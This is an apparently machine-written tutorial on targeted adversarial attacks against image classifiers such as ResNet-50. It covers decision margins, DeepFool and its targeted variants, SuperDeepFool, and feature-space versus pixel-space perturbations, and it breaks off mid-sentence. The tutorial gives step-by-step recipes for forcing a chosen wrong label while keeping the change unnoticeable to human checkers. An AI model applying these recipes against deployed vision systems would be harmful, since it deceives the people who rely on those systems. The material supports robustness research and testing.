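# Adversarial examples made by moving an image toward a target class in feature space

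## Images, features, labels and decision boundaries

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The change can be too small for a person to see, and the attacker can often choose which wrong class the model assigns. One way to make an adversarial example is to find the boundary between the class the model currently assigns and the class the attacker wants, then move the image just across it. This boundary has a simple shape in the space of the model's internal features but a complicated one in the space of pixels, so an attacker may use the features to plan the move but must make it by changing pixels.

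The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces attacks on classifiers back to 1988 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and mentions work from 2004 on linear spam filters. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues worked out an effective attack on neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) independently did the same, and their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name.

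### From pixels to a label

Suppose a 50-layer ResNet classifies a photograph of a mixing bowl, the example that Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) use in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*. He, Zhang and colleagues introduced this network in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) and trained it on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. It gives any picture one of those labels.

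The network takes in a square crop of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the photograph is a list $x$ of $n = 150{,}528$ numbers. An ordinary image file stores each number in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, and researchers usually rescale the levels to run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. Every picture of this size is then a point in the $n$-dimensional box $[0,1]^n$, and altering a picture moves its point. The perturbation $r$ is the altered image minus the original, value by value, so the altered image is $x + r$.

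A neural network is a chain of functions, or layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. In the 50-layer ResNet, the first layer passes 64 small filters over the picture and records how strongly each filter responds at each place on a 112-by-112 grid. Later layers do the same to the responses. The grid shrinks as the number of channels (one per filter) grows, until there are 2,048 channels on a grid of 7 by 7. The network averages each channel over its grid, which leaves 2,048 numbers. These are the features, $\phi(x)$, and feature space is the 2,048-dimensional space in which they are coordinates. (Earlier layers have feature spaces of their own. The term means this last one unless another layer is named.)

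Individual features may not correspond to nameable properties such as "roundness" or "metal rim". Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit, then the images that scored highest along a random direction in the same space, and the second set looked just as coherent as the first. If that holds generally, the individual coordinates of feature space have no special status, and an attacker is at no disadvantage moving along a direction that mixes all 2,048 of them.

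The last layer turns features into scores. For each class $k$ it has a list of 2,048 weights, $w_k$, and a constant, $b_k$, and it computes

$$z_k(x) = w_k^\top \phi(x) + b_k .$$

This raw score is the logit of class $k$. Mopuri and colleagues describe $w_k$ as the network's template for the class. The better the features line up with the template, the higher the score. A final function, the softmax, converts the 1,000 logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the label is the class with the highest logit, $f(x) = \arg\max_k z_k(x)$.

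### The boundary between two classes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the photograph gets a logit of 14 for "mixing bowl", 11 for "eggnog" and 2 for "viaduct". The label is "mixing bowl". Call the current class $c$ and the class the attacker wants $t$, the target class. The margin is the gap between their logits:

$$m_t(x) = z_c(x) - z_t(x).$$

Here the margin is 3 against "eggnog" and 12 against "viaduct". The decision boundary between two classes is the set of images at which they tie for the highest score, so the margin there is zero. If the attacker pushes the margin against "eggnog" below zero, "eggnog" outscores "mixing bowl". The model may still not label the image "eggnog". A third class, such as "soup bowl", may outscore both, so in a targeted attack the attacker has to check all the scores.

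In feature space, the boundary is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a flat sheet, because it is where the margin $(w_c - w_t)^\top \phi + b_c - b_t$ equals zero, and that margin is linear in the features. The same boundary is curved in pixel space, because many non-linear layers lie between the pixels and the features. An attacker also cannot reach every point in feature space. Only some combinations of values for the 2,048 features come from an actual picture, and fewer still come from pictures that look like the original mixing bowl.

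### How pixels move the margin

A margin of 3 is a difference between scores and not yet a distance. To know how far the picture has to move, the attacker needs to know how fast the margin falls as the pixels change. The gradient, $\nabla m_t(x)$, gives this: it is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value, and each number is the rate at which the margin changes when that value changes slightly. For a small perturbation,

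$$m_t(x + r) \approx m_t(x) + \nabla m_t(x)^\top r .$$

The Jacobian, $J(x)$, has one row per feature and one column per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which that feature changes with that pixel value. A small perturbation $r$ changes the features by about $J(x)\,r$. Since the logits are linear in the features, the gradient of $m_t$ with respect to the features is $w_c - w_t$. Multiplying this by the transposed Jacobian gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, $\nabla m_t(x) = J(x)^\top (w_c - w_t)$.

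For this network the Jacobian has about 308 million entries, but an attacker seldom has to write it out. Because the network is a chain of functions, the attacker can use the chain rule to compute the gradient, working backwards from the output one layer at a time. This procedure is called backpropagation, and it is also used to train the network. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) describe it in their survey *Adversarial Examples*.

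The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm, $\|r\|_2$, is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm, $\|r\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The two norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Raising every value in the photograph by one 8-bit step gives an L-infinity norm of 1/255, or about 0.004, and an L2 norm of about 1.5. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives 1 for both norms. The first change is larger by L2, but nobody would see it, while the second may leave a coloured dot. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use both norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and say that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

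The gap between the two norms also helps explain why invisible changes can work. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) consider a single linear score $w^\top x$ and an attacker who may change each input by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker raises the score most by moving every input by the full $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $a$, the score rises by $\epsilon a n$. This rise grows with the number of inputs, while the L-infinity norm of the change stays at $\epsilon$. With 150,528 inputs and a change of one 8-bit step each, the score rises by about 590 times the average weight size. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for this explanation to apply.

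A perturbation's effect on a classifier's score depends mostly on its direction. Random noise raises the score in some places and lowers it in others, and these changes mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on small images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations computed against particular classifiers reduced their accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of only about 0.06.

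### The attacker's problem

All this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs. NIST defines white-box attacks more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, and acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption. Its purpose is to test a system against the worst case. From here on, the attacker has white-box access unless stated otherwise.

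A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines both by the set of labels the attack may produce, which contains only the target in the targeted case and every class except the original in the untargeted case. Carlini and Wagner point out that an untargeted attack is in effect a faster way to run a targeted attack on every wrong class and keep the closest result. If both kinds of attack find the smallest perturbation that works, the untargeted attack never needs a larger one than the targeted attack, but the attacker cannot choose which wrong class results.

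Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted version. For an image $x$ and a target class $t$,

$$\min_{r}\ \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = t \ \text{ and } \ x + r \in [0,1]^n .$$

The goal is to find the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier output the target class while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. Without the range limit, the solution might contain pixel values darker than black, which a standard image file cannot store.

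Solving this exactly is hard because the set of images that receive the label $t$ has no simple description in pixels. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a penalty. They minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss for the target class, which is high when the network gives that class a low probability. They kept the pixels in range and searched over the weight $c$ on the size term. This method finds a small perturbation that works, but doesn't prove that it is the smallest, because the loss of a neural network is generally not convex in the image. With a convex loss, the method would give the exact answer.

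Szegedy et al. (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, altered correctly classified photographs so that AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. If that figure is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, which is how the paper measures distortion on digits, it is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, later looked for the smallest change that would produce any other label, by stepping repeatedly to an estimate of the nearest decision boundary.

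### Two places to notice an attack

The formula measures only the change in the pixels, not what $t$ means, so an ostrich is as good a target as any other. But a person who checks the system's output may see both the picture and the label, and either can reveal the attack.

An adversarial image may look altered, with grain or odd patches of colour. An attack has image-space imperceptibility if people cannot see that anyone has changed the image. This is stricter than the condition NIST mentions, that humans still recognise an adversarial example as a member of its original class, because people can recognise a mixing bowl even in a visibly speckled photograph.

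The label may also fail to fit the picture. Mopuri and colleagues ran seven attacks on their photograph of the mixing bowl, using the GoogLeNet network, and got several different wrong labels, including "eggnog" and "viaduct". Photographs of eggnog nearly always include a bowl-like container, so someone glancing at the picture might not notice that "eggnog" is wrong, or might take it for an ordinary classifier error. The same person would see at once that "viaduct" is wrong. The fooling rate, which is the usual measure of success, counts the two results equally because it is the share of images whose label changes.

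An attack has label-space imperceptibility if people who see the image with its wrong label do not notice that the label is wrong. In *LabelFool*, Liu, Jiang and Jiang (2022) tried to hide the attack in the label as well as in the image. An attack can be hidden in one but not the other. The images misclassified as ostriches had nearly invisible perturbations but absurd labels, as did a photograph of a tabby cat that OpenAI altered for *Robust adversarial inputs* until a classifier called it a desktop computer. A strong perturbation could instead leave obvious noise on the mixing bowl but produce a label that nobody would question.

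Serban and colleagues argue that a machine cannot tell a small perturbation from a large one, so the two are equivalent for the security of a fully automatic system. On that view, a perturbation needs to be imperceptible only if a person may inspect the image, and the label needs to be plausible only if that person also sees the label. Whether a wrong label seems plausible also depends on what the person knows, since most people would not notice a terrier labeled as the wrong breed but a breeder would.

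Researchers have mostly left the choice of label to chance or to the model. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, observe that most studies of targeted attacks pick the target at random or from the probabilities that the network assigns, without regard to what the classes mean. An attacker who cares about both the image and the label would proceed as follows:

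1. Choose a target class $t$, such as "eggnog" for the mixing bowl.
2. Find the boundary between the current class and $t$, using the margin and its gradient.
3. Step across the boundary, in pixels or by way of the features, and keep every pixel value in range.
4. Check that the network now gives the label $t$, and then whether a person would notice the change to the image or the mismatch with the label.

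## Finding the boundary with a target class and stepping to it

To cross a boundary, an attacker has to use the margin to choose a direction in pixel space and a distance to move along it. If the logits are linear in the pixels, one formula gives both exactly. Real networks are nonlinear, so the attacker applies the formula, checks where the new image is relative to the boundary, and applies it again. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built DeepFool on this idea, and other researchers later made it a targeted attack by changing a few lines.

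### The shortest way to a flat boundary

Take a model with two classes, $c$ and $t$, whose logits are linear in the pixels. Write $g_t = \nabla z_t - \nabla z_c$ for the direction in which $t$ gains on $c$ fastest. This is the margin's gradient with its sign reversed. In a linear model it is the same at every image, so the first section's approximation becomes exact: a perturbation $r$ lowers the margin by $g_t^\top r$. The image reaches the boundary when $g_t^\top r = m_t(x)$. Since $g_t^\top r = \|g_t\|_2\,\|r\|_2 \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the perturbation and $g_t$, the perturbation needs a length of

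$$\|r\|_2 = \frac{m_t(x)}{\|g_t\|_2 \cos\theta} .$$

This is smallest when $\theta = 0$, so the best perturbation points along $g_t$. A perturbation at 60 degrees to $g_t$ would have to be twice as long. Because $g_t$ is perpendicular to the boundary, the shortest perturbation is the orthogonal projection of the image onto the boundary, like the perpendicular from a point to a line. This is the boundary step:

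$$r = \frac{m_t(x)}{\|g_t\|_2^2}\, g_t , \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{m_t(x)}{\|g_t\|_2} .$$

The norm is squared because one factor scales $g_t$ to unit length and the other converts the margin into a distance. The same formula works with features in place of pixels, where the boundary is actually flat.

The perpendicular is the shortest path only in the L2 norm. For the L-infinity norm, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues change every pixel value by the same amount, $m_t(x) / \|g_t\|_1$, where $\|g_t\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $g_t$. Each pixel value goes up or down according to the sign of its entry in $g_t$.

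### Choosing among many classes

With more than two classes, the images that a linear model labels $c$ form a polyhedron. Each flat face is part of the boundary with one other class. An untargeted attacker wants the nearest face, so DeepFool computes the distance to every class's boundary and picks the smallest:

$$l = \arg\min_{k \neq c} \frac{m_k(x)}{\|g_k\|_2} .$$

The nearest class may not be the one with the second-highest logit. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) describes the margin as a "distance" and the norm of $g_k$ as a "speed". Suppose the mixing bowl from the first section has a margin of 3 against "eggnog" and 12 against "viaduct". If the norms are 2 and 10 (invented numbers again), the boundary with "eggnog" is 3/2 = 1.5 away, while the boundary with "viaduct" is 12/10 = 1.2 away, which is closer despite the larger margin.

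The choice of target class matters on real networks too. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks for testing classifiers, aims its targeted attacks at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Melamed and colleagues instead took the 100 classes with the highest logits, ranked them by margin over gradient norm, and attacked the best nine. They show two ImageNet photographs on which AutoAttack failed but their method succeeded, using target classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits. In their experiments, the method succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did and on some others, and it ran about five times as fast on ImageNet.

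### DeepFool's loop

In a real network $g_k$ changes from image to image, so the formula is only approximate. DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and then makes a new approximation there. In the notation used so far, the loop is:

1. Set $x_0 = x$ and $i = 0$, and record the current label $c$.
2. While the network still gives $x_i$ the label $c$, repeat lines 3 to 6.
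3. For every other class $k$, compute the margin $m_k(x_i)$ and the gradient difference $g_k(x_i)$.
4. Choose the class $l$ with the smallest $m_k(x_i) / \|g_k(x_i)\|_2$.
5. Compute the step $r_i = \dfrac{m_l(x_i)}{\|g_l(x_i)\|_2^2}\, g_l(x_i)$.
6. Set $x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i$ and add 1 to $i$.
7. When the label has changed, add up all the steps and multiply the total by $1 + \eta$, with $\eta = 0.02$.

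The stopping rule in line 2 accepts any label other than $c$, which makes the attack untargeted. The nearest class can also change from one pass to the next, so the image may start moving towards one class and end up in another.

Line 7 is the overshoot, which makes the total step 2% longer to move the image across the boundary. The formula gives the step to the boundary itself, where two classes tie, and the loop often converges to a point on it. In an exactly linear model, the first step lands on the boundary and every later step has length zero.

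Line 3 takes the most computation because on ImageNet it needs a gradient for each of 1,000 logits, so software versions usually check fewer classes. Users can set how many to check in CleverHans, a library of attacks described in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

With only two classes, the loop is a form of Newton's method, which finds where a curve crosses zero by following its tangent. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the loop typically fooled a network in fewer than three iterations.

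### Aiming at one class

The CleverHans report describes DeepFool as unusable for targeted attacks. That is true of the loop above, but the change needed is small. The attacker fixes $t$ at the start, drops the search for the nearest class, and takes every step towards $t$:

$$r_i = \frac{m_t(x_i)}{\|\nabla z_t(x_i) - \nabla z_c(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\bigl(\nabla z_t(x_i) - \nabla z_c(x_i)\bigr) .$$

*Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) uses a targeted attack of this kind, limited to 30 iterations. Each iteration needs gradients for two classes instead of 1,000.

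As an example, let $x = (0.4, 0.4)$ be a two-pixel image with label $c$. Class $n$ beats $c$ when $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 4$ is positive, and class $t$ beats $c$ when $4x_1 - 3x_2 - 2.4$ is positive. At $x$ these expressions equal $-1.2$ and $-2.0$, so the margins are 1.2 and 2.0. Both gradient differences, $(3, 4)$ and $(4, -3)$, have length 5. The boundary with $n$ is therefore $1.2/5 = 0.24$ away and the boundary with $t$ is $2.0/5 = 0.40$ away.

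Ordinary DeepFool would go to $n$. Its step is $\frac{1.2}{25}(3, 4) = (0.144, 0.192)$. An attacker who wants $t$ takes the longer step

$$r = \frac{2.0}{25}\,(4, -3) = (0.32, -0.24),$$

and lands at $(0.72, 0.16)$, where $4(0.72) - 3(0.16) - 2.4 = 0$. Classes $c$ and $t$ now tie. With the 2% overshoot the image moves on to $(0.7264, 0.1552)$ and $t$ leads $c$ by 0.04. Class $n$ is still 1.2 behind $c$, because the step ran parallel to its boundary, so the label is $t$.

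### When a third class wins

The formula compares $t$ only with $c$. Suppose the example also has a class $s$ that beats $c$ when $3x_1 - x_2 - 1.9$ is positive. At the original image, $s$ is 1.1 behind $c$. But the step towards $t$ also raises the score of $s$ relative to $c$, and at the point where $c$ and $t$ tie, $s$ leads both by 0.10, so the model labels the image $s$. The overshoot doesn't help, as the table shows. Each score is relative to $c$, so a class with a positive score beats $c$, and the class with the highest positive score becomes the label.

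| Image | Length of perturbation | $n$ | $t$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.40, 0.40)$, original | 0 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −1.1 |
| $(0.72, 0.16)$, boundary step | 0.40 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| $(0.7264, 0.1552)$, with overshoot | 0.41 | −1.2 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| $(0.76, 0.13)$, further in the same direction | 0.45 | −1.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $(0.66, 0.08)$, nearest point where $t$ ties for first | 0.41 | −1.7 | 0 | 0 |

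The attacker can keep going in the same direction. This works here because $t$ gains faster than $s$ along this line and catches up after a total distance of 0.45. If $s$ gained as fast as $t$, $t$ would never catch up. This path is also slightly longer than necessary, because the step towards $t$ does not head for the nearest place where $t$ ties for first. That place is a corner where $c$, $s$ and $t$ meet, 0.41 from the original.

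In a linear model, a third class can interfere in this way only if its boundary with $c$ is nearer than $t$'s (leaving aside the small overshoot). A step of length 0.40 can't cross a boundary further away than 0.40, but it can cross the boundary with $s$, which is 0.35 away. DeepFool chooses the nearest class, so it avoids the problem in a linear model. If a targeted attacker picks one of the 999 wrong ImageNet classes at random, many other classes will usually have nearer boundaries and could interfere. The loop therefore has to check that the label is $t$, not just that the image has reached a tie with $c$ or changed label.

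Labib, Mondal and Manab (2023) made this change in *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation*. Their loop, Enhanced Targeted DeepFool, runs until the label is $t$ and the softmax probability of $t$ is above a chosen minimum. They added the minimum because images that had only just crossed the boundary usually got a probability of around 60%. At their chosen minimum of 95%, $t$'s logit has to lead every other logit by at least 2.9, so the final image is well inside the target's region.

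This is possible because their formula uses the absolute value of the margin. Once $t$ has passed $c$, each step therefore pushes the image further in the same direction. In a linear model, every such step doubles $t$'s lead over $c$.

Labib and colleagues tested the loop on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with a random target class for each image and at most 100 iterations. Against a 50-layer ResNet, it succeeded on 97% of images and took 29 iterations on average, far more than the two or three that untargeted DeepFool needs. Against a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, it succeeded on 89% and took 67 iterations on average. The mean perturbations were 2.14% and 11.27% of a "maximum L2 distance" that the paper does not define, so they are hard to compare with other measurements. They also overstate the distance to the boundary, because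 the loop requires 95% probability.

The failed attacks did not come close to succeeding. On one image, the attack on AlexNet had reached a perturbation of 98% when it stopped. A large perturbation takes the image far from where it started, and the direction of $t$ may have changed many times on the way.

The paper also compares its attack's success rate with those of seven other attacks, but this can't show which attack is better because the other figures come from experiments on different datasets with different numbers of classes. For example, an earlier targeted DeepFool by Gajjar and colleagues reached 77% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

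### Where the loop falls short

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their algorithm greedy and do not guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation. Each step is the best one for the current linear approximation, and the algorithm never revises earlier steps. If the first step moves towards a class that turns out to be further away than it looked, part of that step is wasted but remains in the total perturbation.

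Curvature can also keep DeepFool from finding the shortest perturbation, which must end on the boundary and be perpendicular to it. Each DeepFool step is perpendicular to an approximate boundary computed at the current image, but the sum of the steps may not be perpendicular to the true boundary where the image crosses it.

In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) tested whether DeepFool's perturbations end on the boundary and run perpendicular to it. They scaled down the perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attack's success rate dropped sharply only at around 90% of full length, so many of the perturbations had gone past the boundary. Perturbations that ended on it would have begun to fail as soon as they were shortened. The perturbations were further off in direction. On LeNet, a small early network, the cosine of the angle between the perturbation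 and the perpendicular averaged 0.89, where 1 would be perfect. On an 18-layer ResNet it was 0.14, which corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees.

Their correction, SuperDeepFool, adds one operation. It first runs DeepFool until the image has crossed into some other class, at a point $\tilde{x}$. There it computes the direction perpendicular to the boundary, $w$, as the new class's gradient minus the original class's. It then keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along $w$:

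$$x \leftarrow x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x_0)^\top w}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w .$$

Projecting the image makes the perturbation shorter and usually better aligned, but it may put the image back on its original side of the boundary. If so, DeepFool runs again from the new point, and the two operations alternate until the projected image stays misclassified. Projecting three times after each DeepFool step worked less well than running DeepFool to the boundary and projecting once, possibly because repeated projection undoes DeepFool's progress.

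On an ordinary 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, the median L2 perturbation fell from 0.31 with DeepFool to 0.09 with SuperDeepFool, while the average number of gradient computations rose from 23 to 37. Most of the improvement seems to come from the direction of the perturbation. On a CIFAR-10 network, searching back along DeepFool's own perturbation for the exact boundary crossing reduced its size from 0.19 to 0.16, but SuperDeepFool reached 0.10 without such a search.

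DeepFool's error was largest on a network that other researchers had trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits, where its median perturbation was 5.31 and SuperDeepFool's was 1.37. Measuring that network's robustness with DeepFool would overestimate it almost fourfold. SuperDeepFool did not find the smallest perturbation either, since an attack called ALMA reached 1.26 with about twenty times as many gradient computations.

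Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried a targeted version on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It succeeded on 98.2% of them with a median perturbation of 0.22. The untargeted version succeeded on 100% with a median of 0.11, so specifying a target roughly doubled the distance on this network. They could not explain the targeted version's failures. One possible cause is a third class, which the step formula ignores.

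DeepFool's formula also ignores the legal range of pixel values. If the two-pixel image had started at $(0.4, 0.1)$, the step towards $t$ would be $(0.176, -0.132)$, which makes the second pixel $-0.032$. Clipping it to zero gives $(0.576, 0)$, where $t$ is again 0.096 behind $c$. To make up the difference, the attacker has to raise the first pixel to 0.6. In a photograph with many pure black or pure white pixels, clipping can cancel much of a step, so the attacker has to check the label after clipping. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues clip SuperDeepFool's images when they compare it with other attacks.

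DeepFool's convergence proof gives only a limited guarantee. For two classes, the steps converge to a point on the boundary, though not necessarily the nearest one, if the gradient changes smoothly and never gets too small, and the image starts close enough to the boundary.

More recently, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, treat the result of every such attack as an estimate, because any perturbation that works gives only an upper bound on the true minimum, and different attacks find different perturbations for the same image. They therefore run several attacks and keep the shortest result for each image. Their pool of seven attacks includes neither DeepFool nor SuperDeepFool, but one of the seven still uses the formula to make a first linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, which it then adjusts by trial. They include the valid pixel range in the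 problem from the start. To widen the search, they also run some attacks towards the nine most probable wrong classes, but they accept any wrong label that results, whereas an attacker who needs a particular label could accept only that one.

### Why such short steps are enough

The length of a boundary step is the margin divided by the norm of $g_t$, so a short step means that the margin falls steeply. As described in the first section, Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to tiny changes adding up over many thousands of pixels. In partial support, Melamed and colleagues found that a linear approximation predicts a network's output well over the distances that attacks cover, even though the network is far from linear over longer ones. This helps explain why a few steps are often enough, but not why training produces such steep margins.

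In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose an explanation in which natural images lie on or near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. The network is trained only on images from that surface, and its training has two phases. In the first, which is usually fast, the decision boundary moves very close to the surface and follows it. In the second, slower phase, the boundary develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side.

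Imagine a sheet of paper with red and blue dots on it, and a thin metal sheet pressed almost flat against it. The metal passes just below the paper at the red dots and just above it at the blue ones. You have to travel a long way along the paper to get from a red dot to a blue one, but you only have to move slightly down, off the paper, to cross the metal from a red dot.

On this account, an adversarial example is an image just off the surface, in a region where the network assigns labels but had no training images. This would also explain why a perturbation that turns a cat into guacamole doesn't look green: it moves the image at right angles to the surface rather than towards real pictures of guacamole. With many classes, Shamir and colleagues expect the directions towards different boundaries to be roughly perpendicular as well, like $(3, 4)$ and $(4, -3)$ in the two-pixel example.

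They observed both phases in small networks trained on points along a line in a plane, or on a plane in three-dimensional space. For real images, they approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. They then attacked classifiers with perturbations restricted to run either along the surface or perpendicular to it. Perpendicular perturbations had to be only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted ones, while those along the surface had to be 3.6 times as long on handwritten digits, 6.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times on ImageNet.

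These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because most directions in a 150,528-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to a 3,584-dimensional surface. A random perturbation on ImageNet would be about 6.5 times as long as its projection onto the surface. Shamir and colleagues measured a ratio of 5.5 for adversarial perturbations, which were therefore slightly less perpendicular to the surface than random ones. On the digits, the ratio was 3.7, against 7 for a random perturbation. The adversarial ratio was higher than the random one only on CIFAR-10, at 5.6 against 4.9.

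The extra length of attacks along the surface follows from the same ratios. In a linear model, restricting a boundary step to the surface multiplies its length by the ratio of the unrestricted step's length to that of its projection onto the surface. The measured ratios of 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5 almost match the increases of 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7. A margin that fell in a random direction would have given broadly similar results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, without any clinging or dimples.

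The surface is also only a rough approximation. The paper gives an average distance of 38.8 between ImageNet photographs and the autoencoder's versions of them, though its mean squared error implies a distance of about 4. Both are much larger than the roughly 0.15 that an unrestricted attack had to move the image. The small networks are better evidence for the two phases, since in three dimensions a random direction would not be nearly perpendicular to a plane. It is harder to tell whether a large image classifier behaves like them. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the training data, as the account predicts, but it was already small when training began.

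*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) supports part of the account by proving that, under certain assumptions, a perturbation perpendicular to the data can flip a two-layer network's label. The same direction works for every data point, and only the distance needed varies. The proof requires far more perpendicular dimensions than the network has neurons, so it does not cover networks like the 50-layer ResNet.

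It also suggests that the steep slope off the surface is left over from before training, whereas Shamir and colleagues think that training produces it. In such a network, plain gradient descent changes each neuron's input weights only by adding multiples of the training images, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the data keeps its random starting values.

Other researchers dispute that leaving the surface is essential. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reviews the competing explanations and treats the question as open. It cites experiments that also found adversarial examples on the surface. The experimenters regarded these as ordinary errors of generalisation.

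Ilyas and colleagues instead propose that images contain patterns that predict the class but that people can't interpret, and that attacks change those patterns. They trained a new network only on adversarial examples, labelled with the wrong classes that the attack had aimed for, and it still classified many ordinary images correctly, which would be very surprising if the perturbations were meaningless noise. Shamir and colleagues reply that the new network's boundary would closely follow the shifted images and then bend back, ending up near the old boundary, and they regard the two explanations as compatible. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues hypothesise that nearby errors result naturally from the high-dimensional geometry of the surface the data lie on. They began to test this by training networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres.

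## Moving in feature space and carrying the move back to pixels

The boundary step works directly on pixels and treats everything between them and the logits as one function. An attacker can instead choose the features they want, then look for a pixel change that produces them. Researchers describe at least three kinds of attack as moving an image in feature space. The first moves the features across the flat boundary in the last layer. The second copies the features of a chosen picture, usually from the target class, so that the label changes as a result. The third edits a code for the picture's style or content, which a second network, called a decoder, turns back into a picture. The second and third kinds don't use the boundary's position, so they usually move the image further than is needed to change its label.

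### The last layer's boundary

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) describes a deep network as a linear classifier acting on features that it has learned. The boundary between two classes is therefore flat in feature space, and the boundary step is exact there for a move of any length. Its direction is $v = w_t - w_c$, the difference between the two classes' weights, so the shortest feature move to the boundary is

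$$d = \frac{m_t}{\|v\|_2^2}\, v , \qquad \|d\|_2 = \frac{m_t}{\|v\|_2} .$$

The mixing bowl has a margin of 3 against "eggnog", so if $\|v\|_2$ were 1.5 (an invented number), the boundary would be exactly 2 units away. The boundaries between "eggnog" and the other 998 classes are flat too, so the attacker can describe the whole region of feature space labeled "eggnog" with a list of linear inequalities.

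### What a feature move costs in pixels

The attacker can only move the features by changing pixels, so a small feature move $d$ requires a perturbation $r$ that solves $Jr = d$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. For the 50-layer ResNet this is 2,048 equations in 150,528 unknowns, so if there is a solution there are infinitely many. The shortest one leaves out every pixel change that has no effect on the features:

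$$r = J^\top (J J^\top)^{-1} d , \qquad \|r\|_2 = \sqrt{d^\top (J J^\top)^{-1} d} .$$

The second formula gives the size of the pixel change needed to produce the feature move. It requires that the features can all move independently. If one of them is stuck at zero and responds to no pixel, a small perturbation can't change it, and the inverse does not exist.

The price depends heavily on direction. Take a network with two pixels and two features, where the first feature moves 2 units for each unit of the first pixel and the second moves only 0.5 for each unit of the second:

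$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = (1, 1), \qquad m_t = 1 .$$

The shortest feature move is $\frac{1}{2}(1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)$. To make it, the attacker must change the first pixel by 0.25 and the second by 1.0, because the second feature responds weakly. The boundary step computed in pixels instead follows $J^\top v = (2, 0.5)$, so it mostly changes the first pixel, where the network is more sensitive.

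| Route | Feature move | Length in features | Pixel change | Length in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest among features | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 | (0.25, 1.00) | 1.03 |
| Boundary step in pixels | (0.94, 0.06) | 0.94 | (0.47, 0.12) | 0.49 |

Both routes bring the margin to zero. The boundary step moves a third further in feature space but changes the image less than half as much, so the shortest route in feature space is not the shortest in pixel space.

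If the most responsive direction in feature space responds $\rho$ times as strongly as the least responsive one, Kantorovich's inequality limits the penalty to a factor of $(\rho + 1/\rho)/2$. In the example, $\rho$ is 4 and the penalty equals the limit of 2.125, because the example was built to be a worst case. With 2,048 features, $\rho$ could easily be in the hundreds, which would allow a penalty of fifty times or more, although a typical $v$ would not reach the limit.

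The attacker can avoid the penalty by minimising the pixel price instead of the feature distance. Among all feature moves that reach the boundary, the cheapest is

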